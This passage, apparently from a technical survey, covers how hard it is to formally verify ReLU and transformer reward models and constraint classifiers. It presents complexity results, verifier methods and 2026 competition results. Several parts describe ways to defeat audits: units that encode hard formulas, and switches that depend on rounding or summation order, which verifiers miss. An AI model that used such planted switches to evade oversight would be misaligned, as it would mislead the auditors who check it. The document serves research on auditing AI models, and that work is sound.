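The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. A verifier can compute a lower and an upper bound on each unit's weighted sum over the region. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the unit is decided. If k units remain undecided, each of the 2ᵏ ways to set them completes an activation pattern, so solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs answers the question, regardless of how many decided units the network has.

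Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, the number of undecided units. At 1,000 linear programs a second, it takes about 17 minutes with 20 undecided units and about 35 years with 40. Auditing a smaller region usually lowers k, but not in the worst case. All the boundaries in the cut network pass through the same point, so every unit stays undecided in any box around that point.

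### Estimates of the highest score

An auditor may not need the exact maximum, but Froese and colleagues show that even estimating it within any constant factor is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. In their hard examples, the difficulty is deciding whether the maximum is positive. An estimate within a constant factor of a positive number must also be positive, so the sign of the estimate would show whether the maximum is positive.

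This result has little bearing on reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary, which makes ratios between scores meaningless. It makes more sense to measure error as a difference between scores. But multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 also multiplies any difference by 1,000, so a hardness result is informative only if it holds for small weights and compares the error with the size of the network.

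Such results rest on a 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad about formulas with three different variables in each clause. It is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The highest score of the network for a formula with m clauses is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether that score is m/3 or at most 0.3m. With 128 clauses and 512 units, the score is either 42.7 or at most 38.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 98.6% of the time.

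Håstad's theorem holds for any percentage above 87.5. The limit is 87.5 because a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so some assignment always satisfies at least 7/8 of them. The highest score therefore lies between 7m/24 and 8m/24, and someone who knows only m can answer 7.5m/24 and always be within m/48 of it. Reducing this maximum error by any fixed fraction of m is NP-hard.

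For single-input networks, Bournez and colleagues prove a matching result for the minimum number of violated clauses. That number can always be guessed to within m/16, and doing better by a fixed fraction of m is NP-hard. They prove this for width 3 on valid codes and for width 4 on all inputs from 0 to 1. In 2018, Weng and colleagues showed that verification is hard to approximate for networks with one output and unlimited depth.

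Allowing a tolerance in the specification doesn't make verification easier either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that only has to distinguish cases where some output comes within a distance δ of a target region from cases where every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is accepted for cases in between. The problem is still NP-complete at width 6, both for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU.

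Another idea is to measure how steep the network can be. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, tests on a fine enough grid can prove a bound for every input in between. But finding the smallest such L is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any factor is NP-hard with two. The proof for two layers adds a final ReLU unit to a network from the positivity problem. If the original output is never positive, the new output is constant and the smallest L is 0. Otherwise the smallest L is above 0, so any estimate within a constant factor is enough to tell the two cases apart.

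A relaxation still gives a correct but loose upper bound quickly, and that bound may be good enough for a particular reward model. But the theorems show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee close bounds for every network.

### Random noise in the weights

The hard networks have neat weights such as ½ and ⅔, while training produces messy ones. If the hardness depended on exact coincidences among the weights, a little noise might remove it. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on contrived examples, but in 2004 Spielman and Teng showed that its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers. In this approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, noise alters every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise.

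Soltanalian applies it to ReLU networks. Every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and is then rounded to a fine grid. For a weight just above 1, that standard deviation is about as large as the worst rounding error in a common 16-bit format. The theorem is that if a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time for every starting network, NP would be contained in BPP, which very few theorists expect. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

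The proof has to show that noise rarely changes the right answer. The clause construction on its own isn't enough, because its threshold may leave a margin of only 1/6 on each side. Meanwhile, the network has up to 14m weights and constants, and their errors add up. Soltanalian bounds how far a change in each one can move the score at any input. These factors sum to at most 23m, and the average size of the noise is 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹, so the average total movement is at most

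23m × 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.009m.

From about 19 clauses onwards, this exceeds 1/6.

Håstad's theorem gives a gap that grows with the number of clauses, m. The highest score is now either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. For every m, this margin is nearly twice the average movement caused by the noise. The noise is a sum of many small independent contributions, so its total rarely rises far above the average. It changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

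A fast verifier would then give a fast randomised test for satisfiability. The test would build the network, add noise, and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected time. The verifier would exceed that limit in at most 1% of cases, and the test would almost always determine correctly whether the formula is satisfiable.

Soltanalian also compared the two kinds of gap numerically, using side-by-side copies of the eight-clause network. When the gap grew with the number of copies, the noise level at which his bound guaranteed an unchanged answer half the time stayed near 0.0011 from one copy to 128. When only one copy carried the contradiction, that level fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

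The theorem doesn't cover every amount of noise. In another experiment, with noise of 0.042, the correct answer survived about 70% of the time with one copy and 99% of the time with 128 copies. At 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima systematically, and adding copies no longer brought the survival rate close to 100%. Networks with that much noise may or may not be easier to verify.

### Worst-case networks and trained networks

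Each hardness theorem here shows that no fast verifier can handle all networks of some kind. Even in the noise theorem, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Preference training chooses weights differently, and none of these theorems shows that the networks it produces are typically hard to verify. Showing that would require describing which networks training tends to produce and proving that most of them are hard. Soltanalian says that fast algorithms may exist for networks with few undecided units, or with margins that training creates.

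None of them shows that trained networks are easy to verify, either. The collision-avoidance networks from the previous section have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, and counting layer by layer gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ linear pieces. Reluplex certified most of these networks with far fewer case splits than that bound, but it ran out of time on four others of the same shape.

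The worst case matters most when someone wants an audit to fail. A developer who trained a reward model can reasonably estimate verification time from how long verifiers take on similar models. An outside auditor who receives only the weights can't be sure they came from ordinary training. The supplier could have added units that encode a hard formula.

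## How hard is it for transformers and for computer arithmetic?

The hardness theorems so far concern ReLU networks that use exact arithmetic. Language reward models are transformers and run on chips that round the result of every operation, usually to 32 bits or fewer. Rounding changes the complexity of verification very little, but attention can raise it enormously if the text has no length limit.

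Three larger complexity classes come up here:

- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME (the NEXP of the previous section) contains the problems whose yes answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

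Each class contains the one before it, and PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but a problem that is hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

### Networks that round

In a quantised network, every weight and intermediate result fits into a fixed number of bits. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) worked out how hard it is to find an input that violates such a network's specification, for two kinds of specification. A linear specification is a set of linear inequalities, such as "speed at least ¾ and score above τ". A bit-vector specification can refer to single bits, as in "the last bit of the grip reading equals the last bit of the speed reading".

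| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An exact network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network and a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

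Rounding doesn't remove the hardness, because the network that encodes a satisfiability formula needs only weights such as ½ and 1, which computer number formats store exactly. If a network is quantised, an input that causes a violation is enough to prove it. Each number in that input has a fixed number of bits, so the proof never needs endless digits.

The PSPACE cases arise because the problem description includes the number format. A short description can specify a million bits per number, and a single input then takes up at least a million bits. A violating input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem description, too long to serve as short evidence. If violating inputs exist, at least one has a short description under linear specifications, but possibly none does under bit-vector specifications.

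Verifying ReLU reward models and constraint classifiers remains NP-complete with rounding, because the requirement that R(x) ≤ τ throughout a box is linear and number formats used in practice have at most about 64 bits. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity in a 2021 proof of PSPACE-hardness to its richer specifications, although some readers had taken the proof to show that rounding itself makes verification harder.

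### A proof about a different network

Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated exactly, and a proof about the exact network may fail for the program that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic also gives 1. But the 32-bit format has no number between 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, so adding from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴ and gives 0. Adding in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

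Suppose someone adds this term to the toast-carrying network:

100 max(0, 4x₂ − 3 − d).

When d = 1, the unit is off over the whole square because 4x₂ is at most 4, so the proof that no bad input scores above 2 still works. When d = 0, the unit switches on at every speed above ¾, and the input with half grip and full speed scores 102.

Szász and colleagues planted switches of this kind in an image classifier. Some responded to the precision of the arithmetic and others to the order of the additions. Every verifier they tested missed at least one.

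The order of additions matters in practice because a graphics chip splits long sums among many processors, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and the number of inputs processed at once. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, saw disagreements without planting any switch. They trained language models to memorise invented secrets and refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 model-secret pairs, they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, both in batches of eight and one at a time.

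The two runs disagreed on 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked a secret in at least one run. For one pair, the verdict changed from unsafe to safe. The runs differed in batching and software path, so rounding is a likely cause but not the only possible one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run reproduced every output. Even an exhaustive test result therefore holds only for the way the model was run.

One remedy is to leave a margin for rounding. By a standard bound, a 32-bit sum of n numbers, added in any order, differs from the exact sum by at most about

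(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 2,048 numbers, the bound is 0.012% of the sum of their absolute values. For d, the bound is about 4, which is larger than d, so a verifier that allowed for it could not certify the altered toast network. However, these margins add up from layer to layer and may become too wide for a verifier to prove anything about a deep network.

Software-level verification looks for counterexamples in the program code, including its number formats, instead of the mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the result always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.00000286.

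Eight such tools were tested on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the tasks, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they are far from being able to verify reward models with billions of weights.

### Is there any text the model accepts?

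The corresponding problem for transformers is satisfiability, which means deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) note in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that their results don't change if "accepts" means that the output reaches a chosen number. We can therefore read "accepts" as "gives a reward above τ", with every text counted as bad, as in the ReLU proof. For a constraint classifier, "accepts" means that it lets an unsafe text through.

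Unlike a box of robot states, which has a fixed number of dimensions, a text can have any length. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for a common idealised transformer, meaning no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer in every case. In this transformer, each attention head uses only the positions with the highest relevance score (hard attention), and the network receives exact position numbers and computes without rounding.

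The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The first row holds one tile, the second two, the third three, and so on. The puzzle fixes the first and last tiles and restricts which tiles may sit side by side or one above the other. No algorithm can always tell whether some number of complete rows can meet all these conditions, because the rows can record the successive memory states of any computer program, with the last tile showing that the program has stopped.

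A text can list the tiles row by row, and a transformer with four layers can check it:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, one head attends to the previous tile, one to the next tile, and one to the tile in the same column of the next row. Small ReLU networks then check the rules.
3. The fourth layer collects the results and accepts if no tile breaks a rule.

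The transformer accepts exactly the correct tilings, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the puzzle. A computer can find an accepted text, if there is one, by trying all texts in order of length. If there isn't, the search never ends, and no other method can always prove that the transformer accepts no text.

The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable with a fixed number of bits, because long texts then contain stretches that can be cut without changing the rounded network's answer. If the position encoding is also periodic, a transformer that accepts any text at all accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position encodings.

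An undecidable problem can still have many solvable cases. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn to compute. Whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one text is undecidable, but they translated such programs into a form that existing verification tools can check. For each benchmark program, learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds. These programs are short and perform tasks such as recognising balanced brackets, and nobody has an automatic way to turn a trained reward model into a C-RASP program.

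### How a small transformer can count so high

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. They prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, even with a fixed number of bits per value.

The proof relies on small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. The simplest one accepts texts of the form

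0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

At each # sign, a head attends to the most recent earlier # sign, and the network checks that the new four-bit label is one more than the old one. It also checks that the labels start at 0000 and end at 1111. With 20-bit labels, the transformer is only modestly larger, but the text needs over a million blocks.

The labels can also restart at zero each time they reach the end. Each pass through the labels is then a row of a grid, each label marks a column, and the symbol after the label is the content of the cell. An attention head can find the cell directly above any given cell by giving the highest score to blocks with the same label and choosing the rightmost when there is a tie. It can therefore compare the two cells however long the rows are.

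Now treat each row as one long binary number, and require it to be one more than the number in the row above. The network can check this cell by cell, because each new digit depends only on the digit above it and on whether the neighbouring cell passes on a carry. With N-bit labels there are 2ᴺ columns, and counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2 to the power 2ᴺ rows. If each block takes N + 2 tokens, the shortest accepted text has roughly the following length:

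| Bits per label | Columns | Rows | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 960 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2 × 10³¹² |

In the full proof, the rows record the memory of an arbitrary program that uses up to 2ᴺ memory cells, so the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

A reward model built like the transformers in the last row of the table would have a spurious high-reward input that nobody could write down. A violation in a ReLU network always has short evidence, but for these transformers there may be no short evidence either that a violation exists or that none does. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

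### How closely hard attention matches softmax

Deployed transformers use softmax attention, which gives position j a weight proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is its score. In exact arithmetic, every position therefore gets some weight. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that if the highest score exceeds all lower scores by enough, the smaller weights round to zero. In a common 16-bit format, a gap of 18 is enough. Softmax then behaves exactly like hard attention that averages over tied positions.

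The match depends on how hard attention breaks ties. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines what softmax transformers can recognise at fixed precision if each position attends only to earlier ones and has no position encoding. Everything they recognise can be defined by combining and nesting statements of the form "this occurred somewhere earlier". *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that hard attention has exactly the same power if it breaks ties to the left, and strictly more if it breaks them to the right. For example, a head that breaks ties to the right can read the symbol just before the current one, which is impossible when ties go to the left.

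The high counter needs ties to be broken to the right, because it has to find the most recent block with a given label. When ties are broken to the left, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. The EXPSPACE result therefore doesn't carry over directly to softmax at fixed precision. The NEXPTIME bound doesn't either, because any equivalent transformer that breaks ties to the left might be much larger than the softmax one. The bound of Sälzer and colleagues does cover softmax, but in their transformers every position can attend to the whole text. In reward models built from chatbots, each position usually attends only to itself and earlier ones.

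Real models also have position encodings, which can supply the missing tie-break. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) adds a small term to the scores that favours positions further to the right or left. At fixed precision, this term can take only a limited number of distinct values (at most 65,536 with 16 bits), so the method works only up to some input length. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), rounding makes such conversions harder because the combined error must stay too small to change the output.

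### What a context window changes

Deployed reward models have a limited context window, so they have finitely many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁶¹⁵ texts of up to 512 tokens and about 10⁴¹⁸³⁸ of up to 8,192.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that, for texts of at most L tokens, satisfiability is NP-complete if L itself counts towards the size of the problem, and NEXPTIME-complete if only the number of digits in L counts. The first result suits a reward model with a fixed window, because reading a full window takes at least L steps. An accepted text is then short evidence of satisfiability, so certification is a coNP problem, as it is for ReLU networks. The window also rules out the extreme counters, since even the one with three-bit labels needs more than 8,192 tokens.

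Some cases within the window are still hard. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is coNP-complete for transformers with only two attention layers and one head per layer. Their proof encodes the same graph-splitting problem as some of the ReLU proofs. The text contains one bit for each point in the graph. The first layer computes two summaries for each possible line between points, and the second adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. The construction contains no ReLU units, so attention alone is enough to make certification hard. It also works with modest precision and without extremely fine margins.

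A single attention layer with one head is easy to certify. Suppose the text ends in a fixed marker, and the reward is the average that the head computes there. The weight bᵢ and value vᵢ then depend only on position i and the token at it, and

R = Σ bᵢvᵢ / Σ bᵢ.

All the weights are positive, so R exceeds τ exactly when

Σ bᵢ(vᵢ − τ) > 0.

Each position contributes its own term, so a verifier can choose the token with the largest term at each position separately. For 8,192 positions and 128,000 tokens, it computes about a billion terms instead of scoring 10⁴¹⁸³⁸ texts. Feng and Stiller extend the method to models whose earlier layers combine only a few neighbouring tokens. A second head adds another fraction with a different denominator, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others. Exact certification is then coNP-complete, though the known hard cases can have extremely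 small margins.

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if there is no limit on the length of their reasoning. Whether such a model ever gives a high score is then undecidable even for a single given prompt, so limiting the prompt alone doesn't make certification decidable. If the reasoning is also capped and the model always chooses its most likely next token, certification is back in coNP.

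If the model samples its reasoning at random, an auditor might require that every bad text have at most a 10% chance of getting a high score. Feng and Stiller study this kind of requirement for leaked secrets and prove that certifying it is complete for a class between coNP and PSPACE. Even for one text, the verifier may have to add up the probabilities of exponentially many lines of reasoning.

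## How do existing verifiers work, and how far do they reach?

Hardness theorems describe the worst case, but people who build verifiers care about the networks they actually meet. Most of the leading tools use a method called branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each unit's weighted sum over the region under audit, one layer at a time.
2. Replace every undecided unit (one that could be on or off) with a relaxation made of straight lines.
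3. Use the relaxation to compute an upper bound on the score. If the bound is at most τ, the requirement holds in this region.
4. If not, run the network on promising inputs. If one is a counterexample, the search ends.
5. If there is no counterexample either, pick an undecided unit, split the region into a case where it is on and a case where it is off, and start again on each.

The requirement is proved once every case is.

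### One split on the toast network

The toast-carrying network from the first section scores grip x₁ and speed x₂ by

R(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − ½) − 3 max(0, 2x₁ − 1).

Its highest score on the square is 2. Suppose a verifier has to prove that no input in the square scores above 2.1.

The first unit's sum lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between −1 and 1, so both units are undecided. Interval bounds treat the units separately and again give 3, which is too loose.

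A relaxation with lines does better. If a unit's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's graph. The first unit raises the score, so the verifier needs its upper line, which is ¾(x₁ + x₂). The second unit lowers the score, so the verifier needs its lower line, λ(2x₁ − 1). Together they give

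R ≤ 3λ + (1.5 − 6λ)x₁ + 1.5x₂.

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum is at a corner of the square. With λ = 0 the bound is 3, no better than before, and with λ = 1 it is 4.5. With λ = ¼ the grip term disappears and the bound is 2.25. This is low enough to prove the threshold of 2.5, which interval bounds couldn't prove in the first section, but not the threshold of 2.1.

The verifier therefore splits the second unit:

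- Off (x₁ ≤ ½): the first unit's sum is now at most 1, so its upper line becomes ⅔(x₁ + x₂). The score is at most 4/3 × 1.5 = 2.
- On (x₁ ≥ ½): the first unit's sum can't be negative, so that unit is on too and needs no relaxation. The score is exactly 2 − 4x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most 2.

Both bounds are below 2.1, so one split completes the proof. In the second case, fixing one unit also decided the other, which is largely why the method often needs far fewer than 2ᵏ cases for k undecided units. With a threshold of 1.9, both halves would have failed, and the counterexample would have been the input with half grip and full speed, which scores 2.

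### Cheap bounds and exact solvers

Verifiers differ mainly in how much work they do on each case and how many cases they need.

Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, but they don't account for units sharing inputs. A verifier can still use them to prove the threshold of 2.1 if it splits the grip's range instead of splitting a unit. This takes three strips, cut at 0.55 and 0.7, compared with two cases for linear bounds.

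The bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared linear bounds with a variant that used intervals for some inner layers. The two methods' output bounds agreed almost exactly on a digit classifier labelled 256×2, but differed by up to 5.6 on the 256×4 version and by up to 792 on the 256×6 version.

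Linear bounds avoid much of this by expressing every layer in terms of the original inputs. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, passes the lines backwards from the output to the input. Its successor α-CROWN also uses gradient descent to adjust the slope of each unit's lower line, which we set by hand when we chose λ = ¼. Other tools push a zonotope through the network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by a limited amount. Two units that depend on the same input can share a direction, so the verifier doesn't treat them as independent.

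Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly. It gives each undecided unit a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and requires the unit's output t to satisfy

t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t ≤ ua, t ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force t = z when a = 1 and t = 0 when a = 0. If the switch a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle between the unit's graph and its upper line. A general-purpose solver starts from that relaxation and then branches on the switches.

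Satisfiability-based solvers also split units into on and off, but they learn from the cases they rule out. If the solver finds that no violation is possible with unit 3 on and unit 17 off, it records this as a rule and skips every later case with that combination. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition described below, works this way.

| Method | Work | Bound on the toast network |
|---|---|---|
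| Intervals | one pass forwards | 3 |
| Linear bounds, slope fixed at 0 | backward passes | 3 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | many backward passes | 2.25 |
| Mixed-integer programming | up to 2ᵏ linear programs | 2 (exact) |
| Satisfiability-based solving | up to 2ᵏ cases, fewer if the rules are useful | 2 (exact) |

The first three methods are sound and run in polynomial time, but they are incomplete. Exponential running time arises only when a verifier starts to split the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it builds the splits into the bounds so that it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case. A graphics card can then process thousands of cases at once. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's runs handled 49,888 cases in ten rounds. Each case takes very little time, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

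### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems and equally priced hardware since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the instances come from one easy benchmark of small text classifiers, and without it the share solved falls to 91%.

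The benchmarks closest to reward models and constraint classifiers, and the ones that show the limits best, are these:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety functions for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Encoded satisfiability formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 |
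| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The text classifiers are the closest to a constraint classifier. One dataset contains questions asking whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU units classifies them. Each box encloses the vectors for rewordings of a sentence that should preserve its meaning, and the classifier passes if it labels every point in the box correctly. It passed on 418 boxes and mislabeled at least one point in each of the other 662, even though its training had targeted such boxes. As with the boxes of Kezins and colleagues, a mislabeled point need not correspond to any real sentence.

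The learned safety functions are small, but the audit covers the whole bounded state space, as an audit of a robot's reward model might. Three tools solved all twelve instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

Three tools also solved every collision-avoidance instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The instances include the score requirement that Reluplex did not resolve for four networks in 2017. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds but never splits the problem into cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties in this benchmark.

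Four tools solved all the satisfiability formulas encoded as networks, which had up to 100 variables. The encoding resembles the one used in the NP-completeness proof, so even networks built to be hard can be manageable at this size. Another benchmark rewrites ordinary networks so that more units are undecided, without changing what the networks compute. A supplier could do the same to obstruct an audit. Two tools solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, while a third solved fewer than half.

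Even tiny transformers remain difficult to verify. The two in the benchmark have two or three layers, and the property is only that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who also created the benchmark, removed the easiest instances and set a limit of 100 seconds for each of the rest. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark can't be used to check ACT's result, because the developers also removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably get a perfect score too. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

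In a longer test before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted to verify 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to make verification easier, with 1,000 seconds for each property. It timed out on 2,994, or 5%. On one task, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's competition, with 2,575 solved instances, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 16 benchmarks then and 24 in 2026, so the increase to 3,164 solved instances doesn't measure progress.

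### Wrong answers

Some verifiers can report false properties as proved or give invalid counterexamples. In 2026, Agate had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. Agate was an early prototype, and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The winner had one incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved instances, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

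These counts are probably too low. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, runs the network on many inputs and reports "proved" if the resulting outputs stay far enough from a violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the 2026 competition credited it with 204 proofs because no other tool refuted them.

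Rounding makes the scoring even harder. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose from 5 to 17, and those of another tool, CORA, rose from 2 to 20. But with a tolerance, a correct proof of the exact property can be marked wrong, because another tool may find an input that violates only the relaxed property. In 2026, a counterexample therefore counted against another tool's proof only if it violated the exact property on a fixed software setup.

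### The distance to language reward models

Published language reward models commonly have 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is 14 to 200 times as many as VGG-16 and about 26,000 to 360,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

The difficulty of verification depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. The VGG-16 properties concern small changes to one image, some of them to a single pixel, and most units can't switch between active and inactive within such a small region. The small trainable network in *OR Else* has about a million weights, well within the competition's range. On a benchmark of image classifiers of similar size, α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties, found 127 counterexamples and left 28 open, but those properties also covered only small neighbourhoods of single images. An audit of a reward model for spurious high-reward inputs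 would involve a far larger region, because it would have to cover every vector that a bad response can produce.

A robot's reward model is a better candidate for verification. The one that Christiano and colleagues trained has 128 units, fewer than half as many as a collision-avoidance network, although a robot may have many more sensor readings than that network's five inputs.

Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools keep the whole network and its bounds on one graphics card. At 32 bits per weight, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters alone take up 108 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on several cards. The first divides both the weights and the verifier's own matrices among the cards. With two cards, it cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it falls back on interval bounds for some layers, which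 caused the large differences described above. The second divides only the weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. Its bounds were identical to the last bit, and it cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither technique removes the bottleneck in complete verification. Once the verifier starts to split, it must store a slope for each unit in each case. For a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes as well. They used only two cards, and their largest convolutional network had about 95 megabytes of weights.

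Some researchers verify parts of larger language models instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) for small neighbourhoods of five sample texts. These bounds don't cover the output of the whole model or texts outside those neighbourhoods. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

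### Proofs that someone else can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but users normally have to trust a verdict of "proved", and even leading tools make mistakes. A proof-producing verifier therefore keeps a log that a separate program can check. The log contains the tree of splits, the lines used for each undecided unit, and a short list of multipliers for each final case.

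The multipliers show that the bound follows from the constraints. In the toast example, the case with the second unit on comes down to one identity:

2 − 4x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 + 4(½ − x₁) + 2(x₂ − 1).

Neither bracket can be positive here, because x₁ is at least ½ and x₂ is at most 1. The score is therefore at most 2, and the multipliers are 4 and 2. For the other case, the upper line gives

4/3 (x₁ + x₂) = 2 + 4/3 (x₁ − ½) + 4/3 (x₂ − 1),

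where again neither bracket can be positive. A standard theorem about linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear relaxation rules out a violation.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region, that each line bounds its unit, and that the multipliers give the claimed bound, regardless of how the verifier chose its splits or slopes. It can use exact fractions, which keeps the verifier's rounding errors out of the proof. A developer could therefore run a complicated search on expensive hardware, and an auditor could check the result with a program small enough to inspect by hand. The proof still applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not to the rounded version that runs on a chip.

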